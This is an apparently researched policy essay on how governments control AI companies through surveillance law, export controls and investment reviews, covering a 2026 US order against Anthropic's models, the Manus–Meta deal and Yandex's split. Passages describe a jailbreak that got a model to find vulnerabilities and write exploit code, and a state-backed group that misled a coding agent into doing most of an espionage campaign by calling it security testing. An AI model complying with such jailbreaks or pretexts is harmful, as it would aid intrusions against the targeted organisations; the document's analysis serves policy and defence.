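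Legal experts disagree about how far the law reaches. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, whose lawyers argued that the law does not let agencies order a manufacturer to plant back doors and does not bind the manufacturer's foreign subsidiaries. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied in 2019 that the text matters less than whether a company could resist a demand from the Party-state, and he saw no reliable way to do so. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks Western readers make too much of Article 7, a general clause similar to others in Chinese law. But he, like Clarke, thinks the authorities' leverage doesn't depend on this one statute. In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the broad reading of the law as a reason for Congress to act.

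American law also contains compulsory powers, but in more specific statutes. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government direct communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to cover many businesses with access to communications equipment. The CLOUD Act covers data on foreign servers. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Chinese or European officials can therefore make the same argument about American cloud providers that American officials make about ByteDance.

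The main difference is that companies can challenge American orders in court. Yahoo challenged a surveillance directive in a secret court in 2008 and lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Apple refused in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a phone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Resisting can still harm a company. CEPA notes that when Anthropic would not lift limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. These courts might give a foreign government only limited reassurance, since Section 702 exists to collect information on foreigners and gives them few ways to object.

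These laws mainly concern communications and records. No public case settles whether either government could use them to take a foreign company's model weights from a server in its territory. But a demand for secret help would probably not become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no government has made such a demand.

### What partners learned in joint ventures

The cases above are few, and they became known because someone objected. Economists have larger samples from joint ventures in China, where a foreign company and a Chinese partner own a new firm together. China long required joint ventures in many industries, so foreign companies gave up some knowledge in exchange for market access.

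Kun Jiang, Wolfgang Keller, Larry Qiu and William Ridley, in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (2018), used administrative data on all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007, about a quarter of the world's total. They compared the productivity and innovation of the ventures, their Chinese partners and other firms in the same industry. Foreign investors had picked larger and more productive partners, which makes it harder to tell how much those partners gained from the ventures. They still found substantial technology transfer to the venture and to the Chinese parent. Other Chinese firms in the industry also gained, perhaps twice as much as they did from wholly foreign-owned investment. The gains were larger when the foreign partner was American, and firms that did more research benefited most.

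*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li, 2020) examines whether Chinese carmakers learned from their joint ventures with foreign brands. It uses consumer surveys that rate cars on separate dimensions, such as the engine, the brakes and the interior. If a joint venture made particularly good engines, its Chinese parent's own cars also improved more in their engines than in other respects, compared with the cars of Chinese firms that had no tie to that venture. But the ownership tie explained only a modest part of the improvement in Chinese cars, roughly a tenth. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served several manufacturers also spread knowledge, whether or not the firms shared an owner.

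Both studies support the idea that joint ownership helps a partner learn, and the car study suggests how much partners would learn without it. Their findings apply only partly to AI. The Chinese car makers shared factories and staff with their foreign partners every day, unlike a sovereign fund with non-voting shares. They also started well behind those partners, whereas leading Chinese AI laboratories are now close enough to the frontier to learn from a published paper or a rival's API. The car makers absorbed their partners' methods over years of joint production, but a single employee can copy a model's weights in an afternoon if the company's security doesn't prevent it.

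## What can a government forbid an AI company it does not own?

Italy let Sinochem keep its Pirelli shares but restricted what Sinochem could do with them. A government can also give orders directly to a company, without restricting its shareholders, as long as the company's staff and servers are within its jurisdiction. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, in which the government held no shares, to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals worldwide.

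### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had released the two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

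Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a second model without a licence. The order took effect immediately and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

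The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*, cites press reports of another worry, that Anthropic, without the administration's approval, had given access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China.

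Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

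Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The company argued that if this were enough to recall a model, hardly any developer could release a new one.

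In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, so it was not a neutral judge. But if the results are right, a Chinese user could already get the same help from a Chinese model without the technique in the Amazon report.

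On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Nayyar puts the list at more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its other partners, including foreign ones, but said it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

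In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised officials earlier access to new models, threat reports before publication, and staff and computing power for joint research.

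### How one letter can create a licence requirement

BIS normally controls exports through public rules and lists that apply to every company. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. The department doesn't publish the letters, but public restrictions often follow.

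The government can issue an is-informed letter quickly because few people have to agree to it. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. The order to Anthropic did not go through an interagency review.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services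 in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but they found no precedent for the order's breadth. The order was based on a provision about the military intelligence services of specific countries, yet its licence requirement also covered people with no link to those services, such as a Canadian paralegal.

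The order also applied inside the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export, known as a *deemed export*. A chip company with a controlled design, for example, has to know the nationality of the engineers who will see it. It must obtain a licence for each foreigner who needs one or keep the design from that person.

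This rule fits the transfer of know-how quite well, because an engineer who has studied a design can take that knowledge home. At Anthropic, the first letter required a licence both for employees, some of whom know how the company trains its models, and for customers, who learn nothing about training when they ask Fable 5 to correct a contract. It also left business customers to work out which of their staff were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

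The second letter made compliance much easier by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. For these organisations, the department stopped asking about each user's nationality and relied on employers to supervise the users.

### Is using a model an export?

The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers while customers abroad use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as a mismatch with export law, which assumes that a controlled item moves from one jurisdiction to another.

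In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. This position also ruled out deemed exports. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In his letter, he treated access through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model, as a "release" that needs a licence.

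Mayer Brown sees a second departure from earlier rules, which had covered weights or source code, because the order appeared to control the model itself. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996 and refers to something else.

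There is still good reason to care about access. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group behind it. The group told Anthropic's coding agent that the task was defensive security testing, and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group never had the weights, so the old test of whether an item has moved would have missed the transfer.

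The campaign shows why a government might want power over remote access, but not that Congress has granted that power. The Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate under ECRA, suggests that many legislators think Congress has not. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and that the Senate version has sponsors from both parties. The bill's supporters were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres.

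The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence act. One of them covers Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad, but its provisions on this would not settle whether letting a foreigner query an American model counts as an export.

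On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its own product. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane say in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on the claim, so the department could use the same legal theory again.

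### The control on model weights

The government also had a more conventional way to control the weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it also added certain model weights to the Commerce Department's control list, under classification 4E091. Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement, since a government has no practical way to contain a file that anyone can download.

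Industry and allied governments protested against the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half. So when Lutnick restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, his department required licences for conversations with a model but was not enforcing its general control on exporting weights.

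BIS removed 4E091 in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and that its new restrictions mainly concern chips and foreign companies' access to computing power.

The control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The government can still use general restrictions on dangerous users and uses, such as section 744.22, and can restrict a particular company by letter. An American company that wanted to sell its weights to a foreign buyer might well receive such a letter, if officials heard of the plan in time. The repeal may change little in practice, because companies that earn their money from subscriptions have their own reasons not to sell their weights, but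 it removed the standing rule for the transfer that is hardest to reverse.

Mayer Brown suggests an option between a private letter and a permanent rule. BIS could define the models it is concerned about by their technical parameters and place them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a licence.

### What the order achieved without shares

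The order supports much of the argument that a government does not need to own an AI company if it can switch off the company's best product in an evening. Anthropic thought the government was wrong but complied at once, at considerable cost. A majority shareholder could not have acted as quickly, because it would have had to call a board meeting.

The government's influence also extended beyond the letter. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. On 26 June another developer limited the release of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next laboratory come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at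 our disposal". Anthropic's promises of early access and advance reports resemble the information rights that large investors negotiate. Proposals for a government stake in AI companies need a justification other than the power to stop a release.

The order was much less successful at separating foreigners from Americans. It was meant to keep two models from foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to them, including those who used Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws. State ownership would not have helped, because a government-owned Anthropic would have had the same gaps in its customer database. The company lacked a system for checking identity. Even with one, it would have trouble identifying the users who matter most, since spies who deceive a model about their purpose are unlikely to give their true nationality when they open an account.

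The order also came after foreign customers had been able to use Fable 5 for three days. The US government had early information about the model, because Anthropic had worked with it and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. An order about access also has little effect on the other routes. It doesn't protect the weights from theft, and it cannot recover the answers that a foreign laboratory has already collected for distillation.

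Whether the order was justified depends on how seriously one takes a small failure in a very capable model's safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept users of Fable 5 from using these abilities, and the company had said at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a technique that unlocks a wide range of abilities at once. An official who learns of a first, narrow jailbreak cannot know in an afternoon whether a broader one is close. Suspending access for a few weeks costs money but is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

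This argument is stronger for the first days of the order than for the third week. Once Anthropic had shown officials that weaker models could do the same, officials needed evidence of some further danger to keep Fable 5 off, and they have not published any. CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about the administration's motives. Just Security notes speculation that it had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. When asked on 19 June whether he saw the company and its chief executive as threats to national security, Trump replied "not now, but a week ago, maybe".

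At Kessler's hearing, members of both parties criticised the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. A letter lets officials act before they have worked out a general rule, but other developers cannot tell from it which flaw would lead the department to stop their own models.

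### The allies' loss of access

The first letter did not distinguish between rivals and allies. According to Nayyar, Washington did not consult its closest intelligence partners or NATO members beforehand. At the G7 summit a few days later, President Macron of France called the controls "strictly nationalist" and warned that American suppliers could cut off access from one day to the next. The partial release did not help foreign governments and companies, because the trusted partners on the list were American.

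Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, build a broader argument on this episode. They call the United States and China *producer states* and all other countries *dependent states*, though some of these depend on the producers more than others. Dependent states will increasingly need frontier models to find weaknesses in their own power grids, banks and hospitals before attackers do. But they can use these models only with a producer state's permission, which it can withdraw within days and without notice, even from allies. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

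Most states cannot escape this dependence by training their own models. The two authors cite estimates that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They think smaller states can still control where a model runs, which data it uses and who supervises it. They recommend that these states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, retain their own experts, and prepare open-weight models as a backup.

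Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they qualify its main claim. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, so a country that loses access to a frontier model for two weeks does not become defenceless. The danger they describe is mostly in the future, and grows as defenders come to rely on these systems.

The open-weight reserve is also weaker than the models it would replace. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI presented in July 2026. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 recent vulnerabilities in browser software, it never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of success, while the best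 closed models did so about twenty times. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

Each time Washington cuts off an ally, Chinese models become more attractive there, so a policy meant to preserve an American lead could enlarge the market of its main rival. But Beijing may want the same power over its own companies. Nayyar cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such limits, a foreign ministry that replaced an American subscription with a Chinese one would depend on Beijing's permission instead of Washington's. If the ministry had downloaded the weights and had the chips to run them, neither government could switch the model off,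 but the ministry would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version.

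## Can an AI company move abroad and take its technology along?

Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's letter at once because its managers, servers and bank accounts were in the United States. A company that wants to escape such orders might try to move abroad with its engineers and code. Several Chinese AI start-ups have tried this. The best known is Manus, which moved to Singapore, but Beijing still blocked its sale to Meta.

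### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that divides a task into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, writes the software that directs existing models. The company doesn't train base models from scratch, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, so it is not a frontier AI company. Its technology consisted mostly of code, product design and the experience of about a hundred people, which made the company much easier to move than a laboratory that trains its own models.

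Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the history of the company behind Manus. The founders set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus. Around 2023, a second company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was registered in Singapore. So for about two years, Manus was domiciled in Singapore while its engineers still worked in China. It released the product in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm.

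Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI, which gave Manus a reason to cut its ties to China. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the company moved almost immediately after the US Treasury raised questions about Benchmark's investment in it. Manus took its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, cut the remaining Chinese team and ended its services in China. By December 2025 it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The parties never disclosed the price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion.

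Such moves are common enough to have a nickname, "Singapore-washing", which means using the city-state to distance a company from its Chinese origins. In 2024 Bloomberg's *China's AI Startups Head to Singapore in a Bid for Global Growth* described more practical motives. The founders of Tabcut, a start-up from Hangzhou, moved to Singapore to find investors and foreign customers, and could also buy Nvidia's latest chips there, which American export controls kept out of China. Kerry Goh, an investor quoted in AsiaOne's *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry*, went further, saying that a base in Singapore reassures clients that neither China nor the United States controls a start-up's intellectual property. Since the Manus case, nobody can give that assurance about a product first developed in China.

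### What Beijing said, and what others said for it

Within two weeks, on 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said that the ministry would assess with other departments whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced the outcome of a foreign investment review of the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the whole announcement in one sentence, which prohibits foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project and orders the parties to revoke the deal. The decision does not name the parties or give reasons, and it cannot be appealed under Chinese law. On 28 April the foreign ministry said that China conducts such reviews in accordance with its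 laws.

State media and experts close to the government gave the reasons that officials had left out. The state broadcaster's English channel, CGTN (2026), argued that the company had gradually moved its key staff and technology abroad until its Chinese entity was a shell with a few minor activities. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects similar comments. Shen Ziying, a lawyer experienced in investment reviews, raised concerns about foreign control of key algorithms, the loss of a research team that had worked in China, and the origin of the data. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry, warned that other companies might follow the same path if the government allowed this case.

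These comments are a good guide to how Beijing wants companies to understand the case, but they are not findings by the review office, which may have had other reasons. Shen said that Meta and Manus should have given advance notice of the deal and had not. Meta maintained that it had complied with the law, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The Chambers piece goes further than Shen, inferring from the circumstances that the order was a way of protecting the domestic AI industry from American buyers.

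According to Semafor, Beijing had reportedly approved Manus's move to Singapore. The analysts Semafor interviewed think the company went too far when it sold itself to a large American company less than six months after leaving. If they are right, the departure of staff and code did not by itself provoke the ban, and officials could tolerate a Chinese-founded company in Singapore as long as an American rival didn't own it.

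### How Beijing reached a company in Singapore

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The Chambers article gives a plausible reconstruction of how Chinese law reached the deal. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the review rules require companies to report an investment in key technologies if the foreign investor gains actual control. The order refers to the Manus "project" rather than the Singaporean company, which allowed the office to treat the early work in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. Even after a deal has closed, the rules let the office require an investor to dispose of its shares and restore the earlier state of affairs. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under these rules,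 which took effect in 2021.

Many lawyers had expected Beijing to rely on its technology export rules, as it had in the dispute over TikTok's algorithm. Before the order, *When Singapore-based firms clash with Chinese regulators*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, described the central issue as whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology. Officials would have had trouble proving that it had. The export catalogue's entry for AI interaction interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and nobody has shown publicly that Manus's software fell under it. An investment review judges the whole transaction, so officials did not have to identify which technology had been exported without a licence or who had taken it abroad.

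Beijing has since started to close this gap. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporters of these technologies must already register with the commerce ministry, including when control over technology in China passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* interprets this rule on foreign control as codifying the Manus case, meaning that officials could in future demand an export licence for a similar deal wherever the company is domiciled.

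China's licence requirement is still a draft, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirmed on 3 December. It would cover the weights, source code and training techniques of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. The 10²⁶ threshold matches the one in the American control on model weights that Washington has since repealed. Technology that a company has already published would not need a licence. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, though a Chinese provider that owns the servers might get its licence automatically.

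Beijing's third means of pressure was the founders' presence in China. In late March several news organisations reported that Manus executives could not leave the country. The Financial Times called it a travel ban, while The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being. Executives under investigation may treat such advice as binding even if it is not a formal ban. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

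The investment review was the only one of these tools that Chinese authorities are known to have applied formally. But a Chinese office cannot enforce an order in Singapore or California, so the parties must have had reasons to comply. The founders had been in China during the review. Tencent and two other early investors, HSG and ZhenFund, do much of their business there. Meta's social networks are not available in China, but its annual report for 2024 shows about $18 billion in revenue from customers based there, roughly a tenth of its total. None of the parties has said publicly which of these considerations mattered, but without such considerations the one-sentence order might have had little effect.

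### What the order could and could not undo

Meta had owned Manus for four months and had already connected the two businesses when the order to undo the deal came. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June. Meta also told its employees to stop using Manus for company projects. The founders and the three early investors then bought the shares back at the same $2 billion valuation. Chinese regulators did not let new investors join the buyback, because they wanted a strict return to the state before the deal. Even so, the shareholders changed, as Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside investor. Benchmark left with several times what it had invested.

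The separation also affected individual users. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione* reports that some had until 23 August to download data created after the day of the sale, before Manus deleted it. The company resumed independent operations on 1 September. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*.

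Two companies can separate their shares, accounts and stored data, but Meta's engineers still know whatever they learned about Manus's design between January and April. No outsider can check whether every copy of the code is gone, and nobody has published an account of what Meta obtained. The loss to China may have been small, since Manus relied on base models that others had trained, but the office issued its order too late to prevent it.

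The order also left the move to Singapore in place. The parties had to restore Manus to its state just before the sale, when it already had its headquarters in Singapore and almost no business in China. No public account mentions an instruction to bring the engineers or the code back. Beijing did get an owner it preferred, and the company has promised to build products for the Chinese market, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*.

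### Companies that split themselves

MiroMind, another start-up with Chinese roots, settled with the authorities before a buyer appeared. Its founder, Chen Tianqiao, made his fortune in Chinese online games and lives in California. He has put $100 million into the company, which employs more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle. The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up, which has scientists in Singapore* reports that Chinese officials contacted his team in March 2026 and warned it not to transfer technology out of the country unilaterally. Chen responded by splitting the business into Chinese and foreign parts, which may no longer exchange information or code and which keep movements of staff, data and assets to a minimum.

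Chen said the arrangement felt like cutting off his own limbs, but that it satisfied the regulators. It gives each government a separate company on its territory, so selling the foreign company would not transfer later work done in China. But it cannot divide the knowledge the scientists already had when the companies were separated. The evidence that the arrangement works also comes from Chen himself, and Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua University professor who used to work for him, disputes his account of the company's conduct. Dai told The Washington Post that he left because MiroMind had tried to force him to move abroad, which Chen denies.

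Other founders avoid the problem by starting abroad. The Hindustan Times article describes people who arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea and forgo Chinese state grants, so that they never build anything in China that Beijing could claim. The separation from China is not always complete. One company in Singapore has Chinese and Singaporean managers and is looking for American investors, but contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering. Chinese officials could pressure these contractors as easily as they could a Chinese company's own employees. Several founders in Singapore cited reports that China has extended travel restrictions on AI researchers to their relatives. Such restrictions may keep some people in China, but these founders gave them as a reason not to return.

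### Could an American laboratory leave?

When Manus left China, it took a hundred employees and relied on models built by others. An American frontier laboratory would need to move far more, and *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could prevent such a move without asking Congress. The paper considers a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage entirely. Such a company could not keep using American cloud providers, because the government could give orders to them instead, so it would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad.

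The chips are the hardest part to move. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government could refuse a licence. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need millions. This step of the argument is convincing, and it might hold even without an export ban, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres and would not simply hand over the contents. A company could try to build new data centres in another country first. Redwood replies that Washington could then press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to cut the company off. Redwood admits it has no good estimates of where each company's computing power is.

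Redwood points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as a way to cut off a relocating company's money. The act allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and almost any relocation would involve transactions with foreigners. International banks would also avoid a company under American sanctions to protect their own American business, so the company would struggle to pay its staff. Courts have recently ruled against President Trump's use of the act for tariffs, but Redwood considers this irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, whereas the act provides for freezing assets.

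The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president less power over intellectual property because it exempts "information or informational materials", except for material that certain export controls already cover. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they halted the first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether it protects model weights. Without a standing export control on weights, the government might have to impose one quickly by letter.

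Redwood also argues that a company could not leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. It expects a public shock similar to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and drastic action from the White House. The June order to Anthropic supports this, since the provocation was much smaller than the loss of a whole company. A slow move would be harder to notice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already have teams in Singapore, and a company could do more of its research there each year. Redwood thinks the government would resist this too, but officials would have to decide when an ordinary expansion had become an exit.

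The argument is less reassuring about individuals or teams who leave. Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, which it calls "cut losses and escape". It thinks they would fall behind their American competitors because they would lack computing power and probably wouldn't remember enough. This may well be true of a group that starts its own company on an island. But a team that joins a foreign laboratory would have chips, colleagues and money from the start, and might save the laboratory months of failed experiments. The rival state would then have gained a capability even though the team's former employer and all its computers remained in the United States.

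A copy of the weights is even easier to separate from the company. Redwood expects investigators to become suspicious if a very capable model appears without a large training run, and notes that the government could arrest those responsible. Both would deter a company that wants to sell the model openly, but a foreign intelligence service can use a copy secretly. Running the model for its own staff takes far fewer chips than training it did. Any arrests would also come after the copy had left the country. Redwood makes a strong case that a frontier company cannot move abroad and stay at the frontier, but it shows much less about whether the company's capabilities can be transferred abroad.

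### Yandex: a Dutch parent with a Russian business

The Russian internet company Yandex shows what each country keeps when a company is domiciled in one and operates in the other, and the two become hostile. Its parent, Yandex N.V., was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq, but nearly all its business was in Russia. In 2019, under political pressure, it gave a new foundation a veto over large share purchases and transfers of important intellectual property. Russian universities and business groups had seats on the foundation's board. Moscow thus gained protection against a foreign takeover without buying the company.

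After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex N.V.'s shares. In 2024 the company agreed to sell its Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion at the time. Russian rules required a discount of at least half the fair value because Yandex N.V. was registered in the Netherlands, which was on Moscow's list of unfriendly countries. The sale closed that July.

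Yandex's search engine, taxi service, brand and language models stayed in Russia, as did most of its engineers. By the company's figures, the operations it sold had produced more than 95% of its revenue. The Dutch parent kept the proceeds, the Nasdaq listing, a data centre in Finland, four young businesses and roughly 1,300 employees, many of whom had left Russia after the invasion. It renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI. In September 2025 it announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion.

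Nebius and Yandex both kept the know-how, because some of the engineers who had built Yandex's data centres went to Nebius while colleagues with much the same knowledge stayed in Moscow. Nebius could also buy Nvidia's newest chips and raise money from American investors, which Western sanctions and export controls made very difficult for Yandex. With chips and capital, a fairly small team was able to build a large AI business outside Russia.

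Registering abroad is cheap, and Manus and Yandex both did so well before they needed to. It gave them access to American investors but didn't protect what they still had at home. Manus could move most of its business because it had few employees, no training cluster and customers outside China. Yandex could not take its Russian users to Amsterdam, and an American laboratory would have to leave most of its chips behind. The Dutch registration left Yandex's shareholders with a listed company and a right to sell, but the Russian government set the terms, and the shareholders gave up at least half the value of the company's Russian assets.

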